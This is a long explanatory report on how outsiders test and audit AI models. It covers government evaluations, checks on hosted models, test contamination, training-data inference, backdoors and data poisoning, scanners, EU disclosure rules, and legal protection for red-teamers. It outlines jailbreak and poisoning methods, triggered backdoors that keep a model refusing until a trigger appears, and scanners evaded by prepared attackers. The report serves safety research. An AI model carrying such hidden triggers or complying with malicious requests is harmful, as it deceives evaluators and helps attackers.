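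Even so, the study is much more informative than a refusal rate, and few developers have published anything like it. Casper and colleagues looked at the most-downloaded 2025 model from each of ten leading organisations, and only the documentation for gpt-oss reported tests of deliberate retraining.

### US government tests of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests other developers' models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* lists the American models used for comparison as GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Opus 4 and gpt-oss. Because gpt-oss is also open-weight, the evaluation didn't only compare open models with closed ones.

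NIST (2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. A gap this large matters to a company choosing a model for its customers, but less to a determined criminal, who can retrain an open model instead of jailbreaking it. OpenAI brought the refusals of gpt-oss close to zero by retraining it, so a low jailbreak rate offers little protection once somebody has the weights.

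A figure like 94% applies to the model alone if the tester ran the downloaded weights. A hosted service may add filters and hidden instructions, or run an altered version of the model, so its rate could be higher or lower.

When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it ran the model itself on rented chips with the settings DeepSeek recommended. To check for mistakes in the set-up, it repeated a public science test, GPQA-Diamond, and reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported. This is a sensible check, but a faulty set-up could still produce the right score on one test and go wrong on longer tasks.

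DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with models released two months earlier, but CAISI placed it about eight months behind the leading models. The findings differed partly because CAISI used some tests that weren't public. On GPQA-Diamond, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a private programming test, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing the results, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. The evaluation covered ability and cost, not safeguards.

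### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were public

CAISI conducted its most recent evaluation of an open-weight model jointly with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The model was Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer. The two bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

One test measured how far models got towards exploiting 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The Chinese open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 averaged 32.2% and 24.4%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with either task.

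The institutes tested the closed American models with their outer safeguards switched off. That is the right way to compare ability, but the public can only use the American products with those safeguards on, while anyone running Kimi K3 can get the full ability behind its 32.2% result. The Decoder doesn't mention any retraining of Kimi K3, so a skilled attacker who retrained it might get a higher result.

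The assessment also came out before the public could download the weights. On the day the assessment was published, Krywko (2026) wrote in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot planned to release them by 27 July. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that the company later did so. The institutes must therefore have used either a hosted service or an advance copy. Anyone applying their results to the downloaded file should first rerun some of the tests on it.

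### How to check what a host is running

Many users of open-weight models never download them. A museum without expensive chips, for example, can pay to use a hosting company's copy over the internet. Testers do this too, including those behind some well-known benchmarks. To save money, the host may quantize the weights, which means storing each number less precisely. It may also fine-tune the model, add a hidden mark to its answers or set up the software incorrectly. Any of these could change the results of a safety test.

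*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to detect such changes from the answers alone. The tester collects two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from a trusted copy of the published weights and one from the host. Models choose words partly at random, so the two sets will differ even if the host is running the published weights unchanged. The test checks whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

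The method that worked best lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token or character. It then calculates:

distance = average match within the trusted answers + average match within the host's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy have the same token in 20 of 50 positions on average. If the host is running the same model, its answers should match both each other and the trusted answers in about 20 positions. The distance is then 20 + 20 − 2 × 20, or 0. If the host's answers instead match each other in 30 positions but match the trusted answers in only 18, the distance is 20 + 30 − 2 × 18, or 14.

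To check whether a distance of 14 could be due to chance, the tester can pool all the answers to each prompt, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance. Repeating this a thousand times shows what distances to expect when there is no real difference. If fewer than ten of the random splits produce a distance of 14 or more, the probability of such a result by chance is below about 1%.

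The researchers first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with an average of ten answers to each. The test detected quantization and watermarks at a median rate of 77.4%, with a 5% false alarm rate. It was much worse at detecting a mild reduction in precision that many hosts use routinely. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even after one pass through 1,000 examples of computer code unrelated to the Wikipedia prompts.

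Replacing one model with another was easier to detect. The test always detected the swap, except between closely related Llama models, where it did so about three-quarters of the time.

### Eleven of 31 hosted models differed

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 versions of four Llama models hosted by nine companies. A version passed if its answers matched those from the published weights at either of two common levels of precision. Eleven of the 31 (35%) failed. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, chance would explain fewer than one of these failures. Each audit cost a dollar or less.

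All four of Perplexity's versions failed, as did three of Amazon's four. Every version from Microsoft's Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says the company didn't see the results before publication.

Some deviations were large. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model. But Perplexity's sample answers were unusually similar to each other, which suggests that its system was choosing words less randomly, so the large deviation isn't proof that Perplexity had substituted another model.

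Less randomness in a hosted model's answers could distort a red team's results without making the model any safer. If the host returns nearly the same answer every time, repeating an attack adds very little to its chance of success. Someone who downloaded the model and restored the randomness could get a much higher success rate from the same number of tries.

A failed test shows only that the answers differ, so the tester still has to find out whether the host's version is more or less harmful. Passing doesn't guarantee that the versions are the same, because the result applies only to the prompts in the test. If a host adds a filter that acts only on questions about weapons, its continuations of Wikipedia articles could still match the published model's perfectly. A safety tester should therefore include prompts on the subjects the safety test will cover.

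The published test compares only text. Gao and colleagues suggest adapting it to image generators, which would need a measure of similarity between pictures. For a model that takes images and answers in text, a tester could use the existing method and include photographs in the prompts. This might reveal that a host shrinks photographs before passing them to the model, which text prompts alone could not reveal.

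### Resellers and diverted requests

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies Gao and colleagues' test to services that resell access to closed models, which it calls "shadow APIs", to check whether they deliver the models they advertise. Because closed models have no published weights, the trusted answers have to come from the official service. The study also uses fingerprinting, which tries to identify a model from its characteristic answers.

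*Real Money, Fake Models* compared models from three resellers with the official versions, covering eight combinations of model and service. The prompts included maths and science questions, as well as two collections of harmful requests to check for differences where safeguards matter. One reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed detectably from the official ones on both the maths and the science questions, and fingerprinting also indicated a mismatch. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't prove that a service is providing the official model.

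A host can affect a test without intending to deceive. In November 2026, A Security, an Israeli company, published a comparison of how well models find flaws in practice websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the company sent all requests for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to one provider, because earlier runs through another had heavy "fallback". The term usually means that a service sends requests elsewhere when its first choice is unavailable. A tester who doesn't notice may get a single success rate for a mixture of systems.

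### Keeping track of variants

A tester can examine one file of a model's weights thoroughly and still know little about the versions people use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track.

Casper and colleagues set out 16 unsolved technical problems with managing open-weight models, several of which concern model variants. Checking whether one of two models descends from the other takes little compute, but mapping how the models on a site like Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons. Just 2,000 models make almost two million pairs. The available methods also work less well on models that combine several parents or whose origins have been deliberately hidden.

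Marks hidden in a model's output might help identify it, but they can become undetectable after somebody compresses or retrains the model. Developers could also use cryptography to prove how they trained a model, for example that they left out certain data, but the calculations still take far too much computing power for the largest models.

Tests of tampering have no common standard. Results can depend heavily on the training settings and examples an attacker uses, and researchers measure the attacker's effort in different ways, such as by training steps, computing power or money. Two developers could test different attacks and both claim that their models resist retraining. Testing every combination would cost too much, and nobody yet knows which ones a tester can safely leave out.

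Developers can also filter a model's training data before release. Removing data on a whole scientific field seems to make dangerous knowledge harder to restore, but filtering has done less to prevent simpler behaviour such as toxic language. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question how to extend such filtering to other languages and to images and sound. The question matters for image generators because users can remove any safety filter that isn't part of the model.

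A developer can also delay publishing the weights, which is irreversible. It might first give access to a small group, or let users run part of the model while the rest stays on the developer's servers. Testers could then look for unexpected uses while the developer can still change its plans. But splitting a model makes it slower, and researchers don't know how easily users could reconstruct the missing part.

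Governments that want to restrict a model face the same difficulty with variants. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security issued an order restricting DeepSeek and its models in civilian federal procurement. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) says it is unclear how the order applies to models that others have fine-tuned from DeepSeek's or trained on its outputs.

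## What stays hidden when the training data are not disclosed

If the museum downloads a model, its testers can read every number in the file, but nobody can work backwards from those numbers to a full list of the training documents. The testers therefore can't easily find out whether the model saw their test questions during training, whether it learned from illegal or private material, or whether somebody planted behaviour that only a rare input triggers. Truly open-source models are easier to check because their developers have to describe the training data in detail.

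### When the model has already seen the test

Contamination means that the training data contained the test questions or close copies of them. A contaminated model may recite an answer instead of working it out, so its score overstates its skill. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports on leaks in base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't yet been trained as assistants. Across 20 benchmarks, some of these models reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that weren't in their input. Giving no credit for the leaked examples substantially lowered some models' scores and changed the ranking. A team that builds a product on a public base model can therefore start from a contaminated model without knowing it.

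Test questions that leak into the training data can make a model look safer as well as more capable. Suppose a model gives forbidden answers to 20% of new requests, but its training data included 150 of the 200 requests in a published safety test, each paired with a refusal. If it refuses all 150 and fails on 10 of the other 50, its measured failure rate is 5%, a quarter of the true rate. A leak might also make a model look less safe, if the training data included successful jailbreaks along with the harmful answers.

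FigStep's questions date from 2023, so later models may have been trained on them. That could explain why GPT-4o resisted nearly all of the original pictures but usually failed once researchers added a harmless object to them. A filter that blocked the original pictures but not the altered ones could also explain it. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing what OpenAI trained the model on.

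New tests help, especially with open-weight models. A downloaded file doesn't change, so a test written after the release can't have been in the training data. The tester can also keep the questions secret by running the model on a private computer.

The new requests may be harder than the old ones, so the tester also needs a control, such as an older model whose training ended before either test existed. Suppose the model under test fails on 5% of the old requests and 20% of the new ones, while the older model fails on 30% and 31%. Difficulty then explains little of the gap, and contamination or narrow training on the old test is the more likely cause.

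Without a control, the cause of a gap between public and private test results is much less clear. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on a public science test but fell well behind on a private programming test. Contamination could have helped DeepSeek on the public test, but the gap could also reflect the different skills the two tests measured.

### Guessing what was in the training set

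Membership inference means guessing whether a particular item was in a model's training set. It relies on models tending to find text they have seen less surprising. The simplest version calculates the model's average surprise, called the loss:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

Here, n is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. A low loss suggests that the model saw the text in training, but ordinary sentences such as "The museum is closed on Mondays" have a low loss in almost any model. Stronger methods therefore compare the loss with that of reference models, some trained on the text and some not.

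Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested existing methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. The models had 160 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, so the researchers could check the results. In most settings the methods barely did better than random guessing. One reason is that large models train on vast amounts of data and go through each item only a few times, so a single item leaves little trace. Another is that the line between texts inside and outside the training set is often unclear. For example, a news story may be missing from the set even though most of its sentences appear there as quotations in other texts.

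A stronger attack does somewhat better. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) tested one of the best methods on models with up to a billion parameters, using reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens. The attack beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the probability that a method scores a random member of the training set above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Even at 0.7, the method would rank three in ten such pairs wrongly. An outsider who doesn't know what kind of data the developer used would also struggle to train suitable reference models.

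Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference still works on large language models, but only by combining weak signals from several documents. This suits a tester who wants to know whether a whole benchmark leaked into the training data. However, the tester needs comparison texts of the same kind that were definitely not in that data. If the benchmark dates from 2023 and the comparison texts from 2026, the method may only detect the difference in date. Puerto and colleagues attribute most apparent successes of membership inference to badly designed experiments that allowed shortcuts like this.

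A model's ability to recite a long test question with its answer is much better evidence that the test leaked into the training data than a low loss is. But a model can learn from a test without being able to recite it, so a failure to recite doesn't rule out a leak.

### Illegal pictures in LAION-5B

Until late 2023, according to Fortune (2023), researchers who work against child abuse believed that some image generators could produce abusive pictures of children by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from innocent photos of children. This was a reasonable inference from the outputs, since a model trained on pictures of horses and of purple things can draw a purple horse. But the outputs would look much the same if the training data had also contained real abuse images.

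Researchers learned more when they could examine the training data. Developers trained Stable Diffusion and other generators on LAION-5B, a public index of billions of online pictures and their captions. In Tech Policy Press' *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory says an outside party came to his group with suspicions about the dataset. Because the links were public, the group could submit them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that checks for known abuse images. Such tools reduce each picture to a short code and compare it with the codes of known images.

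404 Media reports that the investigation found 3,226 suspected items and that outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) notes that the group checked only part of the dataset, and comparing codes can't find images that nobody has catalogued. Even so, the suspected items made up fewer than four in every million pictures, so a random sample of 10,000 from the index would probably have contained none.

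LAION, the organisation behind the index, withdrew it. In 2024 it published a new version with thousands of the links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024). Neither step changed the models already trained on the old version.

Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* concludes that generators such as Stable Diffusion were trained directly on abuse images. Counting those images in a dataset doesn't show how much they contributed to what a model can draw, and a generator not trained on any might still produce similar pictures by combining elements of other images. But when a developer keeps its dataset secret, outsiders can't even count the abuse images in it.

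### Training pictures that come back out

An image generator sometimes reproduces a picture from its training data almost exactly. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered such pictures in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). According to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), they prompted Stable Diffusion with the captions of pictures that appeared many times in its training data. They also recovered 1,280 different training images from models that take no text prompt and had trained on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small pictures. The images recovered across their experiments included portraits and company logos, according to the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025).

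These experiments depended on a known training set that the researchers could search. Without one, a tester who gets a convincing portrait may not know whether it shows a real person from the training data or an invented one. Finding a matching photo online can sometimes resolve this. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, recovered training images from several systems, including the closed service Midjourney v4.

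Webster also found that models could reproduce most of a training picture while changing part of it. A generator might, for example, reproduce a poster in different colours. Such copies are harder to recognise, because the tester has to find the original and ignore the parts that differ. These copies appeared even in newer systems whose developers had removed duplicate pictures from the training data.

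Removing duplicates from the training data makes models memorise less, which is good for the people in the photos but leaves outsiders with less evidence of what the models learned from. A recovered picture is strong evidence that the training data contained it, but a failed search is almost no evidence that the picture was absent.

### The odds of guessing a hidden trigger

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a model that makes it behave as an attacker wants when its input contains a trigger, and normally otherwise. Suppose somebody has trained the museum's model to reveal all the treasure-hunt answers whenever a message contains three particular words in a row. If the words come from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible triggers is:

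50,000 × 50,000 × 50,000 = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

A tester who sends a million random three-word phrases has about an 8 in a billion chance of hitting the right one (10⁶ ÷ (1.25 × 10¹⁴)). A tester with the weights could run the model much faster than a hosted service would allow, but even at 1,000 phrases a second, trying them all would take almost 4,000 years.

Real triggers can be easier to find, because the rule a model learns is often looser than the one the attacker intended. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or garbled versions of a trigger often work too, and that in some models a single token was enough. If any one of the three words could set off the museum's backdoor, the tester would need to try only 50,000 words, one at a time.

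Strings quite different from the planted trigger may work as well. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes a search that found mostly meaningless strings of characters with little or no relation in meaning to the planted triggers. On 712 harmful questions, these strings worked almost as well on average as the planted triggers, and on several models they worked better.

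A trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions earlier work in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. In the second case, the backdoor would stay inactive until the museum fine-tuned the model on its own catalogue.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

An outsider can plant a backdoor in a model through data poisoning. Developers collect much of their training data from the public web, so an attacker can publish documents that teach the model the backdoor's rule and wait for the developer to collect them. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be impractical for the largest models.

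In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters more to an attack's success than their percentage of the training data. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

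The researchers also tried a backdoor that matters more for safety than one that produces gibberish. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger the model kept refusing, so it could easily have scored well on an ordinary jailbreak test. It also mostly ignored phrases that looked like the trigger, which makes such a backdoor harder to find by trying similar phrases.

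Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training that follows. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Earlier work by Anthropic, which Microsoft cites, found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, but the researchers hadn't planted them in the first stage. Souly and colleagues' study therefore shows that planting a simple backdoor takes few documents, but it doesn't show that someone could easily plant one that lasts in a finished product.

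### Backdoors that queries cannot find

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors can be practically impossible to find by testing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how a dishonest trainer can use a digital signature to add a backdoor to any machine-learning model. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Roughly, the altered model checks each input for a valid signature. If it finds one, it gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves like the original model.

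To find an input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes that nobody can forge one in a realistic amount of time, an assumption that much of internet security also relies on. If the assumption holds, no practical number of queries will reveal the backdoor. But the guarantee covers only queries, and somebody who could read the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

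The paper also describes backdoors that stay hidden from a tester who has the architecture, the weights and even the training data. Disclosing the data wouldn't help because the attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training, not the data. The proof covers only certain algorithms that learn from randomly generated features, so it doesn't show that someone could hide a backdoor this well in a large multimodal model.

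Both proofs also assume that the attacker trains the model. An outsider who plants 250 web pages doesn't control the training program or its random numbers, so the resulting backdoor may leave traces.

### Scanning open weights

Microsoft built a scanner that looks for traces of backdoors. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner feeds the model the formatting markers that normally surround a user's message, which can make it repeat some of those examples, including the trigger. It then tests phrases from the output. A phrase ranks highly if the model attends to it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt and it makes the model's usually varied answers nearly identical.

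*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But with only 13 clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, by the formula for clean results. At that rate, scanning thousands of downloads would produce hundreds of false alarms.

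The scanner does worse when the trigger produces varied outputs, such as different pieces of insecure code. It may also do worse when the trigger is a meaning instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

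*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes another method, which analyzes the weights without running the model and ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of a trigger. For 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The scan found none of 16 backdoors made by an attacker who had prepared for it, although the backdoors still worked every time in the eight models checked. A scanner's perfect score on ordinary backdoors is therefore poor evidence of how well it would detect backdoors designed to evade it.

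Testers who can only send queries have less information. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) compares two approaches on six backdoored models. Feeding a model's output back to it as the next input found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt. Neither approach found a trigger in one of the models. These rates are far higher than chance would give for a random three-word phrase, so either the triggers were easy to hit or the models' own outputs led towards them.

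The museum could also monitor the model for unusual internal activity while the app is running, which doesn't require knowing the trigger in advance. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares several such detectors. When the trigger was a simple code word that the model had learned well, all of them had an AUC above 0.94. When it was a short biography showing the user was a software engineer, two of the detectors did little better than chance, while the paper's own method was nearly perfect.

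### Triggers in pictures and voices

Microsoft hasn't tried its scanner on multimodal models, which give an attacker more places to put a trigger. A square of ten by ten pixels has 300 colour values, each from 0 to 255, so it can hold about 10⁷²² patterns. Many patterns similar to the trigger would probably also work, and a tester with the weights could use gradients to search for them, but random guessing is even less likely to succeed than it is with words.

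In a typical backdoor, one trigger produces one output that the attacker chose before training. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) describes a more flexible kind for models that read images. The model learns to treat the trigger in a picture as an instruction, so the attacker can decide later what the model should output. A scanner that looks for one fixed response would probably have trouble detecting this backdoor.

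The trigger and the task can also be in different modalities. *Under the Skin* (2026) describes putting text-triggered backdoors in 13 public vision-language models and testing them on ordinary photos with the request "Describe the image". A tester who tried a thousand unusual photos on such a model but always asked the same plain question would never send the trigger. *You Are the Trigger* examines speech backdoors in which the trigger is the person talking. A test that used only one synthetic voice could miss such a backdoor, however many words it included.

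*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that reconstructing the trigger is a popular way to find backdoors in computer vision, but that methods for finding triggers in language are less mature. Someone testing a model that handles both images and text would need to search for triggers in both.

### The EU's public summary of training content

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of what they trained each new general-purpose model on, including open-source models. Developers have until August 2027 for older models. European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. It bears on each of the hidden problems, but only a little:

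| What a tester wants to know | What the summary should reveal | What it can omit |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model saw a test | Names of large public datasets | Individual documents and the names of small datasets |
| Whether it learned from illegal material | A general account of how the developer removed such material | How much the developer found or missed |
| Whether somebody poisoned the data | The top 10% of websites the developer collected from, by amount of content | The other websites and all individual pages |

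A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data used for its modality. A developer that relied heavily on LAION-5B would therefore have to name it, and outsiders could repeat Stanford's check. But a 500-question test would be far too small to appear, as would 250 poisoned documents on an obscure website. For data licensed from publishers, the developer only has to state the modality.

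The template requires the amount of data only in broad ranges. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The Commission says it wanted to protect trade secrets, and that the law requires a summary rather than technical detail. It designed the template mainly for copyright holders and others with legal rights to enforce, which helps explain why safety testers get little from it.

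Many developers were slow to publish even these summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI in a January 2026 search. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rule in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

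More summaries had appeared by then, but they left out much of what the template asks for. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had said which specific websites it collected from. Most said they used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but not which edition, so outsiders couldn't look up what was in it. Microsoft wrote that it "may" take certain steps to filter out illegal content, without saying whether it did.

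AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list, has since grown to 80 summaries. It gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, gets an A and an A+. A low grade doesn't prove that a developer broke the law, because the lab's scoring method also counts optional fields. The lab found no summary for another 46 models that it believes need one, including gpt-oss and Sora 2, but it calls this analysis preliminary and says that summaries are hard to find.

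## Who may test a model, and on what terms

Anyone can download an open-weight model and attack it on their own hardware. To test a closed model, an outsider usually needs an account, which requires accepting the developer's terms of service. These normally include a usage policy that forbids users from bypassing the safeguards. A researcher who sends FigStep's images to find out whether they work may therefore be breaking the same rule as someone who wants the forbidden answers.

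*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies. The terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the research that had exposed faults in their models, including jailbreaks and attacks on image generators. The companies could close a researcher's account or sue. The paper found an appeals process at only three of the seven.

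"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the people involved, but it describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its co-authors. After he reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Losing paid accounts soon cost him hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new ones.

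Breaching a company's terms could lead to a lawsuit under two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue somebody who accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds their authorised access. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue somebody who gets round the technical protection on copyrighted work. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that applying the first law to attacks on AI models is complicated. But OpenAI had already tried to have a lawsuit by the *New York Times* dismissed, partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

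The threat of losing an account can change what people study even if no company ever acts on it, because researchers need the same accounts for their other work. According to Longpre and colleagues, some may choose milder tests, for example by attacking a model with text and avoiding disturbing pictures. That could be one reason published work on images and sound lags behind work on text. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and they point out that it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start. It therefore can't show how much research never happened.

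### A safe harbour for testers

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two such promises:

1. A legal safe harbour. The company wouldn't sue anyone doing good-faith research under its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised access and waive any terms that forbid it.
2. A technical safe harbour. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would also hear appeals and restore any account it had suspended wrongly.

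In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers and stop if they came across other people's private data. They would report faults promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that legal protection would depend on what people did, so a court reviewing the case afterwards would not protect someone who had broken the law or ignored the disclosure rules. This reply works well for lawsuits but less well for blocking accounts, since a developer often has to decide whether to block a suspicious user before it knows what they intend to do.

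One proposal for account access is that universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own access keys and take responsibility for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. A company could still undermine the arrangement by choosing very few partners or leaving out its critics, a risk noted in the proposal. The alternative is an open appeals process after a suspension, which would let the company keep more control but leave the researcher without an account during the appeal.

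In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for good-faith research but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide what counted as good faith, so a researcher couldn't rely on that protection in a dispute. Most companies' protections covered only conventional security research, such as finding a way into other people's accounts, and not jailbreaks. OpenAI extended its protections to "academic research related to model safety" after reading a draft of the proposal, though the limits remained unclear.

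### Where to send a report

A tester who finds a fault has to work out whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting faults in AI, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. Nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations, but only three accepted anonymous reports, which are useful to testers who may have broken the terms of service to find the fault. The reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields.

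Developers offer more channels for reports than they used to. Anthropic, for example, announced in August 2024 that it was expanding its programme of rewards for finding faults in model safety. But each channel takes only certain faults. Google's reward programme defines four kinds of prompt attack and accepts three of them, and it sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere. OpenAI has one form for security flaws and another for harmful content. The survey found provision for public disclosure only in the security form, so somebody reporting a forbidden picture may have less idea of when they can publish.

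Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass flaw reports to competitors, even when the same attack probably works on several companies' models. In response, they built a single form, also called FLARE-AI, that can send a report to several developers and databases at once. The form stores nothing by default, and the person reporting chooses who receives the report. Following a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, it accepts any kind of flaw, including those that are not security problems or have not yet harmed anyone. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, and these trials led to improvements. Nobody has yet measured whether the form produces more reports or faster repairs.

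The paper also says that legal protection for good-faith researchers remains essential. A better form doesn't give a tester permission to run the test.

### What happened when Mindgard reported faults

In 2026 the security firm Mindgard reported three faults in image generation to two companies:

| Fault | Reported | Company's response to Mindgard or the press | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT made sexualised images of real people | 28 January | OpenAI said it had fixed the fault | 19 February |
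| ChatGPT made violent and sexual images from an altered joke prompt | May | Automated reply, then new safeguards after the BBC asked | June |
| Grok made violent and sexual images from the same prompt | 12 June | Automated reply | 14 July |

Mindgard made the first fault public 22 days after telling OpenAI about it, much sooner than the usual 90 days (*OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass*, 2026). Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) reports that a variation of the attack still worked after OpenAI said it had fixed the problem.

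The second report went worse. According to Nairametrics, OpenAI first sent an automated reply, and Mindgard easily got past an early attempt to block the prompt. OpenAI took further action only after the BBC contacted it. The company said that it had looked into the trend and added protections against such prompts, and that it uses both automated systems and human review to block harmful material. Further small changes to the prompt still worked.

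OpenAI also said that its policies forbid attempts to circumvent its safety systems. OpenAI learned of the fault it was repairing because Mindgard, on a strict reading, had broken those policies.

The order of events suggests a journalist's question had more effect than a researcher's report. But the account of the delay comes from Mindgard, which sells red teaming and benefits from the publicity. An automated reply doesn't prove that nobody read the report, and the early attempt at a fix suggests somebody at OpenAI may have. OpenAI could settle this by publishing its own timeline.

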